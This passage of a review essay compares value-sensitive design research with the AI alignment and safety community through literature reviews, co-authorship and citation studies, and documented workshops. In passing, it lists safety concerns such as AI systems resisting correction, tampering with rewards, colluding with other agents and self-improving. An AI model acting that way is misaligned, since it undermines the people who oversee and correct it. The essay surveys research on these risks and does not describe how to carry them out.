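Most of the papers McKinlay and colleagues reviewed tried to align one agent with one other, and few dealt with groups. Yet researchers on multi-agent systems have studied for years how groups arrive at norms. McKinlay and colleagues suspect that this work is missing from the value alignment literature partly because those researchers don't call it value alignment.

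### European authors and Bostrom's readers

For each of the six themes, McKinlay and colleagues list the three papers with the most coded passages. Fourteen papers fill the 18 places, and three of them come from the Delft and Barcelona groups described in earlier sections. A paper led by Pablo Noriega on the design of online institutions ranks first for two themes, "values in value alignment" and the design of aligned systems. The Delft paper on Axies ranks third for "values in value alignment", and Van de Poel's 2020 paper on embedding values in AI ranks second for human-agent teaming. The reviewers were well placed to find this work, since one of them, De Vos, has published on norms with one of Noriega's co-authors.

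This ranking counts passages, so it measures how extensively a paper discusses a theme. A long, discursive article will tend to rank above a short technical one, however influential the short one is. Citations are a better guide to influence, and the safety community is well cited. About 25% of the 172 papers (roughly 43) cite Bostrom. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns what a person wants, also comes up throughout the sample, though the reviewers give no count. They take its prominence as a sign that researchers have worked more on how to learn a reward than on which values to choose.

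In this sample, European authors wrote much of the work on values and design, while the safety community supplied a common reason for concern and a leading technique. The reviewers judged that one of the main motives for the research was the autonomy of AI systems, because autonomous systems may behave unpredictably, resist correction or change people's values. A second motive was the growing role of AI in social institutions. Relatively few authors mentioned the political risk that a small group might choose the values for everyone else.

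About three quarters of the papers don't cite Bostrom, and those that do may cite *Superintelligence* in order to disagree with it. McKinlay and colleagues warn against treating superintelligence as even largely representative of the alignment problem. They give no comparable figure for Friedman or Van de Poel, so the review can't show whether Bostrom is cited more than either.

### Following citations from four papers

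Smart and colleagues began with four papers they considered canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations. One was the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. The other three, from 2021 and 2022, were by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who applied related methods to language models. The team then used the database Semantic Scholar to collect 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four. They sorted the papers by citation count, dropped those that used "value alignment" only in passing, and kept 94.

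It isn't clear how the team arrived at 576 papers. That is too few to include every paper that cites any of the four, but the search can't have required papers to cite all four, because one that the team quotes dates from 2018, before three of the four existed. The software most likely also looked for the phrase "value alignment", but the description is too vague for anyone else to repeat the search exactly.

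The team answered 13 questions about each paper, choosing one of two options or "not applicable". The table gives their main results and how often two annotators of the same paper agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects this agreement for chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values are meant | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
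| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Describes values only "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Two of these results follow almost directly from the choice of starting papers. Training on human feedback usually means maximising a reward fitted to people's preferences, so papers that build on it will use preferences and utility maximisation nearly by definition. Smart and colleagues concede that the 87% for utility maximisation is "not surprising" for this reason, but they don't say the same of the 82% for preferences.

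The sample explains the other main results less easily. Researchers who train models on preferences can still define values and say whose preferences they used. One of the four starting papers, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, stated that the training aligned the model with a particular group, mostly the hired labellers and the researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values. Most of the later papers in the sample were less careful about this.

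Some authors left values undefined on purpose. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, wrote in 2023 that they assumed "no need to solve human values" before aligning an AI model that does research. Christiano proposed the same division of labour in 2018, and it is reasonable for a paper that aims to improve a training method.

Smart and colleagues reply that anyone who optimises preferences is already committed to the theory that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single quantity. That goes too far, because an engineer can use a utility function as a simplification without believing that people's values work that way. But they are right that the simplification affects users whatever the engineer believes. If the city's energy adviser combines fairness and cost into one score, tenants will get advice based on that score.

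### How far to trust the percentages

Smart and colleagues write that agreement between annotators averaged about 85%. The 15 figures that they report for separate questions average only about 70%.

Two annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.22. An alternative measure that allows for most answers being the same is higher, at 0.50. The annotators may have differed over what counts as describing a value, such as whether a list of examples is enough.

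Most of these papers still seem to leave values undefined, though the exact share is uncertain. If the 79% is an average over all annotators' answers, then both annotators found no definition in about two thirds of the papers, and both found a definition in fewer than a tenth.

Other findings are less reliable. The annotators agreed about half the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the figure of 53% means little. Kappa was 0.03 on whether values belong to individuals or groups, and only 0.06 on the number of human raters, even though a paper either reports that number or doesn't.

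The results on raters also conflict. The team reports that 77% of the papers with human raters didn't state how many there were, but it also found that 29 of the 94 papers gave a number, so the share that didn't can be at most 69%. Some of the percentages may count annotators' answers instead of papers, but either way the 77% figure is unreliable.

In the team's defence, they published these statistics, discussed many of their disagreements with each other and said plainly that they did not claim their survey was objective. McKinlay and colleagues' review looks tidier on this point only because it had a single coder, so nobody can calculate how far a second reader would have agreed.

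### What turned up in both samples

Three findings appear in both reviews, which makes them less likely to be accidents of either search. Researchers use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably, often along with "goals" or "intentions". Utility functions dominate the technical work, and little of the literature addresses groups of people with conflicting values. McKinlay and colleagues especially criticized how seldom researchers tried to align several utility functions at once, given how many of them used such functions.

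Both reviews also describe a shortage of human participation in the research. According to McKinlay and colleagues, most researchers test their ideas with simulations or theoretical proofs. Their example is a game in which a software agent must learn to throw a bag of rubbish toward the bin and not into another agent's path. As they point out, hardly anyone would defend the second choice, so the game can't show how a system handles a real disagreement about values. They found a few studies with human participants, but only two that examined alignment while people explored or worked with a system. Smart and colleagues found that a growing number of researchers in their sample replaced human raters with language models, or simulated the humans as well, which they call "alignment without humans".

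The two reviews' findings on how papers define values seem to conflict, but they can both be right. McKinlay and colleagues report that most of the papers they reviewed took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, while Smart and colleagues found that most of theirs didn't state one. McKinlay's team at Bath only included papers with some definition of value alignment, and many of those came from research on agents that reason explicitly about values, which requires a programmer to write down what the values are.

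They also differ on how interdisciplinary the field is. McKinlay and colleagues list contributions from 12 disciplines, including law, neuroscience and philosophy. In the longer abstract on Google's website, Smart and colleagues write that alignment researchers seldom consult the disciplines that study values. In the paper itself, they write that anthropology perhaps has the most to offer. Anthropology is missing from McKinlay and colleagues' list, as are design and human-computer interaction, the fields to which VSD belongs.

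### Value-sensitive design in the two reviews

Neither team searched for VSD by name. Suppose researchers at Delft published a paper on designing the city's energy adviser around its tenants' values. The Bath team's main search would miss it if the abstract mentioned "value-sensitive design" but used none of the team's search phrases. The other team would miss it if the paper cited none of the four papers on human feedback. The same paper could appear in both reviews with a few word changes in the abstract and one more reference.

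McKinlay and colleagues discuss VSD as a neighbouring field. They recommend it, along with participatory design, because its researchers treat finding stakeholders and asking about their values as central tasks and have case studies from real use. They write that drawing on this work would reduce the risk of "reinventing the wheel". They seem to have added this passage late, since their September 2025 preprint had only one sentence on VSD, which called for case studies of how designers had used it to embed values in autonomous agents. The journal accepted the paper that November, so a referee may have asked for more. The only work by Friedman in the final reference list is the 1996 *Interactions* article.

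The reviewers engage more closely with Van de Poel. They cite his values hierarchy as one way to turn an abstract value into something a machine can act on. They also contrast his 2020 account, in which designers build values into an agent, with the idea that an agent should learn what its stakeholders value and try to satisfy them. The second idea is close to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They think Van de Poel's approach is safer because an agent with clear built-in values is easier to predict and audit.

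This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two traditions in either review, but it fits poorly with the review's own conclusion. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems identify values, put them into practice and adjust as those values change. They found that researchers had neglected the last step. Built-in values are predictable partly because they don't adjust by themselves, so somebody has to keep revising them. VSD researchers recommend such revision, though few report doing it.

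Smart and colleagues cite nothing by Batya Friedman, Van de Poel or Van den Hoven, but they do know some of the research from Delft. They rely on a 2024 paper by Arzberger and colleagues, a group based largely at Delft, for the argument that the meaning of a value depends on the situation. They cite Dobbe, also at Delft, for the argument that a safe AI system depends on the people and institutions around it. They also cite the Barcelona group's formal theory, one of about seven works in both reference lists.

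For a better account of values, though, they turn to anthropology, especially to David Graeber. They want researchers to use "thick" descriptions of values, which explain what people do and why in their own social setting. VSD researchers would probably agree, and they have spent three decades trying to turn interviews into designs. This has given them more experience than anthropologists in writing requirements for engineers, though anthropologists may have the richer theory of value.

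Bostrom is also missing from the second reference list, although the reviewers describe several papers in the sample that share his concerns and treat alignment as a way to prevent catastrophe. By 2024, researchers could raise that concern while citing more recent authors. The share of papers that cite Bostrom is therefore a better measure of influence in the older sample than it would be in the newer one.

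### What a neutral sample would need

The reviews cover different periods, which could explain part of the difference between them. The Bath team's sample stops at the end of 2023, and McKinlay and colleagues note an "explosion of interest" in aligning language models since then. Smart and colleagues started from four papers, three of them from 2021 or later, so a large part of their sample comes from that boom.

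A review can also start from the projects that develop large language models, as Chalkidis (2025) does in *Decoding Alignment*. This approach is closer to what companies do than a search of journals, but it would miss nearly all of VSD, whose researchers rarely build such models.

McKinlay and colleagues have published their data, so the easiest useful test would be for another team to answer Smart and colleagues' 13 questions for the 85 papers that McKinlay's team read in full. If far fewer than 82% of those papers used preferences as a proxy for values, the choice of papers would explain most of the difference between the two reviews. If the share stayed near 82%, the criticism would apply well beyond training on human feedback.

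A sample that treated both communities fairly would take more work. The search would have to include "value-sensitive design" and "design for values" alongside "value alignment" and "human feedback". It would also have to use the same dates for both communities and cover philosophy and design journals, preprints and the safety forums. A citation-based search would need starting papers from both sides, such as Friedman's 1996 article and Van de Poel's 2013 paper as well as Christiano's. The screening couldn't require papers to define values or alignment, because the review should find out whether they do. At least two people would need to code every paper, ideally without seeing who wrote it.

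Even then, a single percentage for the whole field could mislead. Suppose 82% of papers on human feedback treat preferences as a proxy for values, as do 20% of papers on VSD and norms (the 20% is invented for this example). A sample with nine human feedback papers for every paper on VSD and norms would give an overall figure of 76%, and an even split would give 51%. The researchers would therefore have to report each literature separately before combining them.

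## Co-authorship and citation studies

Co-authorship and citations are better evidence of contact between two groups than shared topics, because groups can write about the same subject for years without reading each other's work. Nobody seems to have published a citation study of value-sensitive design (VSD) and AI safety. The closest studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, which overlaps with VSD but is a separate community.

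### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness and security. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

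Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches. A paper with only safety keywords scores 1 and counts as pure safety, while one with only ethics keywords scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They dropped authors with only one paper, which left a network of 4,564 authors.

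Roytburg and Miller mainly measured homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group, and found it was 83.1%. They also built a network of papers, linking those that shared an author, where homophily was 71.2%. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, they call their results the first large-scale, quantitative evidence of the split.

The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be quite right, because about 17% of the links run between the two groups, and by the paper's definitions a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. The groups must therefore include mixed authors, who have done some of both, presumably sorted by which way they lean. The figures for each field (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) also fit the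 overall one exactly if every link joins two people from just these two groups. Since mixed authors make up 51% of the network, a fair summary is that people who lean toward safety mostly write with others who lean the same way.

Homophily of 83.1% is still well above chance. Judging by the figures for the two fields, about half of the links would have stayed within a group if the same authors had chosen their co-authors at random. But the method produces some of the difference, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. Two PhD students whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same label, whatever the papers are about.

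### Comparing the network with random ones

To test whether a pattern could have arisen by chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network, or null models, each run 1,000 times. The first kept all the links but reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The second kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who they were.

The first null model doesn't solve the problem with the two PhD students, because shuffling authors' labels also separates people who have written all their papers together, which sets the level expected by chance too low. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then derive the authors' labels from them.

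The null models are more useful for two other measures, both based on pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The first is the number of pairs whose shortest chain of co-authors passes through the best-connected people. The second is the share of pairs connected by a chain of at most five links.

| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
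| Shortest paths through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 50 authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety-ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | |

Roytburg and Miller conclude from the top 1% of authors' 58.0% share of the paths between safety and ethics that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. Most of that concentration is a feature of AI research in general, where a few senior people write with nearly everyone. The top 1% would carry 52.9% of the paths between any two groups picked at random from this network, so only about five percentage points have to do with safety and ethics. The abstract also claims that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the matching result in the paper is for authors, and it isn't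 specific to these fields either, since the share is 86.4% with random labels.

The evidence of fragility is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share of the paths fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both randomised networks. The top 1% is about 46 people, so removing 100 authors probably removed all of them. Their better evidence is that homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. Those 400 seem to write across the divide more than others.

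The difference in reachability, 16.9% against 21.5%, is real but modest. Roytburg and Miller also report that five steps connect 23.6% of safety-safety pairs but only 15.0% of ethics-ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within reach of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics. This looks more like one dense field beside a loose one than two sealed camps. At seven steps, the safety-ethics figure is one percentage point below the average for the two fields, which could be chance.

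The study most needs a comparison with other fields. Researchers in computer vision and language processing also tend to co-author within their own field, and this isn't considered a schism. Without the same figures for a few ordinary pairs of neighbouring subjects, it is hard to say whether 83.1% is unusual.

Roytburg and Miller considered citations but preferred co-authorship, because writing a paper together is a clear sign of collaboration, while citations are a noisy sign of how a work was received. They acknowledge that their method misses influence through reading. This is a serious gap for VSD and AI safety, since a Delft philosopher and a San Francisco engineer could easily read each other's work without writing together.

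### A different definition of safety

Silva and Oduro (2026) found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers in a similar set of conferences, where Roytburg and Miller had found about equal numbers. Their study, *Whose Safety?*, is about how AI research deals with racism against Black people. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, which identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

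Most of this comes from how the studies defined safety research. Silva and Oduro counted a paper only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They put general work on robustness and explanation in another category, while Roytburg and Miller counted it as safety. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels and found close agreement on ethics.

Nobody seems to have recalculated homophily with the narrower definition, although Roytburg and Miller have published their data and code. The result could be higher or lower, since many people who work on robustness have little to do with either community, while the two fields overlap on explanation.

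In Silva and Oduro's count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Nearly 60% of all the safety papers in the count date from 2025. Roytburg and Miller had to leave out that year's proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, because these were not yet in the official databases. Their network therefore mostly shows the field before its largest year of growth, and the newcomers may have brought different habits.

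Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each abstract mentioned. Only 1.1% of safety papers used studies with people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8%. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. These figures probably show the distance between safety research and VSD better than the co-authorship figures do, because VSD depends heavily on studies with people.

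Silva and Oduro's main result is that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities and only eight mention race. This is partly because the definitions usually classify work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this and check the result with measures that don't depend on how a paper is labelled. For example, of 254 papers that focus on race, only three use safety vocabulary to describe the harm.

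### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of AI ethics and safety papers. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work by 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints. This gave them 1,780 safety papers and 3,555 papers in total, up to July 2025. Their safety sample is therefore closer than Roytburg and Miller's to what the safety community reads.

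Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of ethics and safety papers in two main ways. They used a computer to measure how similar in meaning the two sets of documents were from year to year. They also drew up detailed lists of risks and remedies for each field, with 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and labelled it twice, first using only its own field's list and then using both. If an ethics paper gets a label from the safety list the second time, the two fields overlap there.

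| | Mostly ethics | Both fields | Mostly safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Conflicts between people's values, harm to the environment, no way to appeal an automated decision | Opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance, unclear data sources, malicious use | Tampering with rewards, collusion between AI agents, self-improving agents |
| Remedies | Participatory methods, reducing bias, studies of working conditions | Learning people's values and preferences, resisting attacks, explaining models | Monitoring a model's written reasoning, tracing circuits inside a model |

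Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the interest that AI ethics and AI safety share in learning human values perhaps the most striking overlap between the two fields. But participatory methods with stakeholders are common in ethics research and almost completely absent from safety research, and almost all research on plural, conflicting values comes from ethics. VSD and AI safety differ on much the same points, so the comparison with ethics is a reasonable guide on this subject.

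The two sets of documents have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved toward ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging, but add that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Another likely cause is that nearly everyone now studies language models, so researchers who have never heard of each other use many of the same words.

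One annotator did all the labelling, so its reliability is unknown. The choice of ethics conferences also matters, because FAccT has fairness in its name, and papers from philosophy journals would probably have covered biased decisions less and responsibility or autonomy more.

### Do the papers mention the other field?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also come closest to a citation study. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full papers and score each from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field. A paper scores 1 if it never refers to the other field, 2 if it names or cites it in passing, and 3 or 4 if it discusses the other field's positions at length. A second scale measures how far the paper combines the two fields' ideas. Using both scores, they sorted the papers into four groups:

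- 95.4% were disengaged from the other field.
- 72 papers touched on both fields' concerns without dealing with the tension between them ("compartmentalised coexistence").
- 59 papers worked through the differences and looked for common ground ("critical bridging").
- 32 papers mainly set out to discredit the other side ("radical confrontation").

The last group is surprisingly small. Although public quarrels between safety and ethics researchers have attracted a lot of attention, fewer than one paper in a hundred continues them. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were both more common in safety papers.

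"Disengaged" is a harsh word for some of these papers. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers, or roughly two thirds of the total, never refer to the other field. More than a quarter of all the papers do refer to it and still count as disengaged. A paper on detecting jailbreaks has no particular reason to discuss algorithmic fairness, and a passing citation may be enough.

These scores are also less exact than a count of references, because they depend on what a language model classifies as the other field. A safety paper that cites a fairness method purely as a tool could score 1 or 2. But the scores show that safety researchers refer to ethics more often than ethics researchers refer to safety, despite the complaint that safety is insular. This doesn't contradict the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which described the safety community's shared forums and funding. That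 study was about where the community's ideas come from, and a community can cite outsiders and still get most of its ideas from its own members.

### A map of 200 safety papers

In 2026 a group of PhD students in the social sciences mapped the AI safety field. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, starting with landmark papers and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

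More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Universities are at the centre of the network of institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but are much less central, since their staff write mostly with each other. Overall, institutions showed hardly any preference for working with others of their own type. The students think the field looks less like a unified discipline than a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange money, knowledge and computing power but remain independent.

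They also found that authors with several affiliations hold the network together. These authors are under 10% of the total but over 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest path between two others. This is partly a result of the method. The students counted affiliations across each author's papers, so someone with one paper has had little chance to show a second affiliation and also connects few people.

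The map is provisional, and the students who made it asked safety researchers for corrections. One researcher replied that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection contained. Such programmes draw mentors from universities and companies, and their participants may list a university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students who made the map also considered citations but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field.

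The main limitation here is that the map includes only papers that safety researchers regard as their canon, so VSD would appear only if they already considered it part of their field. The map can show that the community has links across many institutions, which counts against the idea of a closed circle of companies, but it can't show links to VSD researchers because it wasn't designed to include them.

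### Where VSD falls in these studies

Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "value-sensitive design" and "meaningful human control", the name of the Delft theory. A VSD paper about a city's energy adviser, presented at one of the twelve conferences, would therefore count as ethics, or as mixed if its abstract also mentioned value misalignment. VSD is in the data, but it is a small part of a much larger category, and Roytburg and Miller give no separate figure for it.

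These studies can't include much Dutch work, because Dutch researchers publish their best-known work in other venues. Van de Poel's 2020 account of how AI systems embody values appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Liscio and colleagues presented their framework for value inference at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, and Siebert and colleagues presented their study of residents' energy choices at HHAI, the hybrid intelligence conference. Roytburg and Miller took no papers from these venues, and neither did Silva and Oduro. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers only from AIES and FAccT, so a paper from *Minds and Machines* or AAMAS could have entered their data only as safety research.

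| Study | What it compares | Kind of evidence | Source of the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety and ethics | Co-authorship | Twelve conferences |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety and ethics | Topics, methods and harms in abstracts | Ten conferences |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Safety and ethics | Topics, and mentions of the other field | Two ethics conferences; safety papers from many places |
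| The 200-paper map | Institutions within safety | Co-authorship | A hand-picked canon |

VSD is smaller, older and more European than AI ethics, so its researchers may co-author with AI safety researchers even less often. It is less clear that its ideas are also further from those of AI safety, because the Barcelona and Delft researchers who work on value alignment are computer scientists who use some of the same mathematics as safety researchers, and few of them take part in the dispute between safety and ethics.

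### Five reference lists

Citation results depend heavily on the counting rule, as the reference lists of five texts show. In the table below, a text counts as citing VSD if it cites at least one work by Friedman, Van den Hoven or Van de Poel, and as citing AI safety if it cites at least one work on AI alignment or by a well-known safety researcher. The table introduces one new text, *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), a study of how AI might help or hinder people who pray.

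| Text | Cites VSD | Cites AI safety or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* | Yes | Yes, four works in its paragraph on alignment |
| Noriega and Plaza, on aligned online institutions | Yes, Friedman | Yes, Russell's 2014 essay |
| McKinlay and colleagues, review of value alignment | Yes, Friedman and Van de Poel | Yes |
| Smart and colleagues, review of value alignment | No | Yes |
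| Roytburg and Miller, on safety and ethics | No | Yes, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky |

All five papers cite alignment research, and three cite VSD. The prayer study is the clearest case of a VSD project that draws on alignment research. It introduces VSD and alignment as related approaches to AI and human values, and its stated aim is to contribute to both.

Both texts marked "no" would change to "yes" under a slightly looser rule. Smart and colleagues cite other researchers at Delft, including Dobbe. Roytburg and Miller cite an article on responsible AI by Sadek and colleagues, who have also written about value-sensitive AI. Whether these citations count as contact with the VSD tradition depends on whether the tradition means its founders, its university or anyone who has used the method.

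These five texts are illustrative rather than representative, because all of them are about values in AI or divisions in the field, topics that call for wide reading. Most AI safety papers are technical, on subjects such as interpreting a model or training it from human feedback, and most VSD papers are case studies of systems such as hospital records. The five texts include neither kind, and citations to the other side are probably much rarer in both.

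### A study that would settle the question

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) is the best model for a proper study of the two communities. It measured collaboration and citations between countries over three decades, compared each with randomized versions, and found that the United States and China had long diverged on both measures. The same method could be used to compare research communities instead of countries.

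The first task would be to decide which researchers belong to each community. Keywords would work badly, because both communities use the term "value alignment". A better method would be to start with a few dozen agreed works from each community and add papers that cite several of them. Papers that belong to both should go in a third group, since assigning them to one community would hide the people the study is looking for.

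The study should cover AAMAS, HHAI, company reports and the main human-computer interaction conferences, as well as the journals, preprints and forums that a fair literature review needs. The researchers would have to collect links as well as formal references, because forum posts usually link to their sources in the text and the safety community would otherwise seem to cite hardly anyone.

They could then count citations in each direction and compare the result with chance. If $C_{A \to B}$ is the number of citations from community A to community B, and $E_{A \to B}$ is the average number in many randomised versions of the network, the measure is

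$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{C_{A \to B}}{E_{A \to B}}$$

A value of 1 means that A cites B as often as chance would predict, and a lower value means that A cites B less often than that. The randomised versions should keep the length of each paper's reference list, the number of citations each work receives, and the years of publication. Keeping the years deals with much of the problem that stopped the PhD students, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and a paper can't cite later work.

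Suppose, with invented numbers, that VSD papers cite safety papers 150 times when 600 citations would be expected by chance, and safety papers cite VSD papers 25 times when 500 would be expected. The ratios of actual to expected citations are 0.25 and 0.05. Both communities cite each other less than expected, but the ratio for safety papers is one-fifth of the ratio for VSD papers. A single measure for the pair, such as homophily, would not show this difference.

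A ratio of 0.25 means little by itself, since any two specialities mostly cite their own literature. Interpreting it would require the same ratio for several other pairs, such as VSD and fairness research, or AI safety and multi-agent systems. If those ratios were also near 0.25, ordinary specialisation would explain the distance between VSD and AI safety, but if they were near 0.7, the distance would need another explanation.

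Citation counts don't distinguish admiration from criticism, a problem that also affects the share of value alignment papers citing Bostrom. So two readers should sort a few hundred citations between the two communities into passing mentions, disagreements, and actual uses of a method or result. The last kind matters most, because ten safety papers that borrowed a way of finding indirect stakeholders would be better evidence of influence than a hundred that only cited Friedman in a footnote.

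The researchers should also measure co-authorship among the same people, because the two measures together would be more informative than either alone. Frequent citation with little co-authorship would suggest that the communities read each other's work but lack the money or opportunity to work together, which a joint grant might fix. If both were rare, a joint grant would probably be premature, and a reading list would be cheaper.

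Co-authorship and citation records would still miss some influence. A safety researcher may hear about stakeholder analysis from a colleague and use it under another name, or may reinvent it. Someone studying these links could look for papers that describe very similar methods without citing each other, then ask their authors where they got the idea.

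## Documented exchanges between the two communities

Members of the two communities have met a few times, and a few authors have written for both. There are too few of these exchanges to measure how close the communities are, but they show which ideas moved between them and in which direction.

### A roundtable in December 2021

The most direct meeting on record was an online panel on 16 December 2021. It included Batya Friedman, who began VSD, and Brian Christian, a journalist who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book on machine learning and human values. The Delft Design for Values Institute organised it with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, and Van den Hoven and his Delft colleague Michael Klenk chaired. More than 50 researchers, policymakers and people from industry attended, according to the Delft institute's *Session with Batya Friedman* (2023). The other panellists,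 Marianna Ganapini and Idoia Salazar, both worked on AI ethics. Christian was science communicator in residence at Berkeley and wrote about alignment research, but no panellist was known mainly for doing it.

PhilEvents' *Value Sensitive Design and the Future of Value Alignment in AI* lists a 90-minute programme, with about 20 minutes for each of three propositions. Neither organiser seems to have published a recording or summary, so there is no public evidence of who argued what. Christian's talk that May, *The Alignment Problem* (2021), had treated alignment as a matter of both ethics and safety, but it doesn't show what he told Friedman. The propositions can still be tested against other evidence.

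Value-sensitive design (VSD) defines value so broadly that a developer still has to choose which values to aim for. VSD researchers disagree about whether to start from a ready-made list or from stakeholders. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) see weaknesses in both approaches. A list can omit a value that matters in a particular setting, and stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words. They would combine the two, starting with a list written for AI.

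Values also change. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly influence them. If the city's energy adviser kept telling tenants that low bills matter most, they might come to agree, and the adviser would then look well aligned. A developer couldn't use VSD's definition to decide whether that counts as success. VSD offers good ways to look for values, but the proposition goes further than that.

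Value-sensitive design (VSD) does not solve the main practical problem of building alignment into engineering, as its own supporters' concessions show. In *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* (2019), Steven Umbrello wrote that VSD has no clear way of embedding values in a design, and used Van de Poel's values hierarchy to help fill the gap. Tools for AI developers have appeared since. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) gives chatbot teams a toolkit for drawing out stakeholders' values and using them in a prototype, but it only proposes a way to evaluate the toolkit.

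**No reliable measure shows whether an AI system is aligned with a given value.** This proposition is the best supported of the three, though less so than in 2021. The tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) presented several newer tests. One uses more than 14,000 cases to compare the values a language model states with the actions it chooses. Another shows a model choices in which a deep value and a superficial preference go together, then separates them to see which one the model learned. Both tests improve on asking a model what it values. But a model could pass the first by acting consistently on the wrong values, and the second requires someone to decide in advance which value is the deep one. For a contested value such as fairness in heating prices, the proposition still seems right.

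The propositions also depend on each other. Without a clear target, nobody can measure whether a system has reached it, and without a measure, nobody can show that VSD has solved the practical problem.

### A workshop in Amsterdam

Klenk organised a longer meeting in Amsterdam from 15 to 17 March 2023, with funding from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Delft institute. Van de Poel and Jonker sat on its scientific committee. The invitation, listed on PhilEvents as *The Value Connection*, took its statement of the problem from Russell, Gabriel and Christian. It described the debate as "siloed" and so far confined mainly to technical researchers. The plan was to form a network of 30 people from computer science, philosophy, political theory and social science. Seven places were open to applicants, who did not need experience in value alignment.

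*Keynote at The Value Connection workshop* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reports that Christian gave the opening address, which it dates to 1 April, probably by mistake. Alignment's vocabulary and its leading authors had clearly reached Delft by then. It is harder to tell which ideas reached Berkeley in return. In *The March 2023 value connection workshop* (2023), the Delft Design for Values Institute reported lively debates and a plan to meet again in September, but no particular finding or disagreement. In March 2026, Van de Poel's institute did not include alignment among its examples of interest groups, although its AI Act group may well discuss the subject.

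Safety organisations had asked similar questions earlier. At a workshop in Long Beach in December 2017, the Future of Life Institute (2017) asked who should have the right to decide when values conflict, and through which political processes. The organisers chose the philosophers Thomas Metzinger, Joshua Cohen and Patrick Lin and the writer Sam Harris to give the lightning talks, although VSD researchers had been working on a practical version of that question for two decades.

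### VSD researchers write about AI

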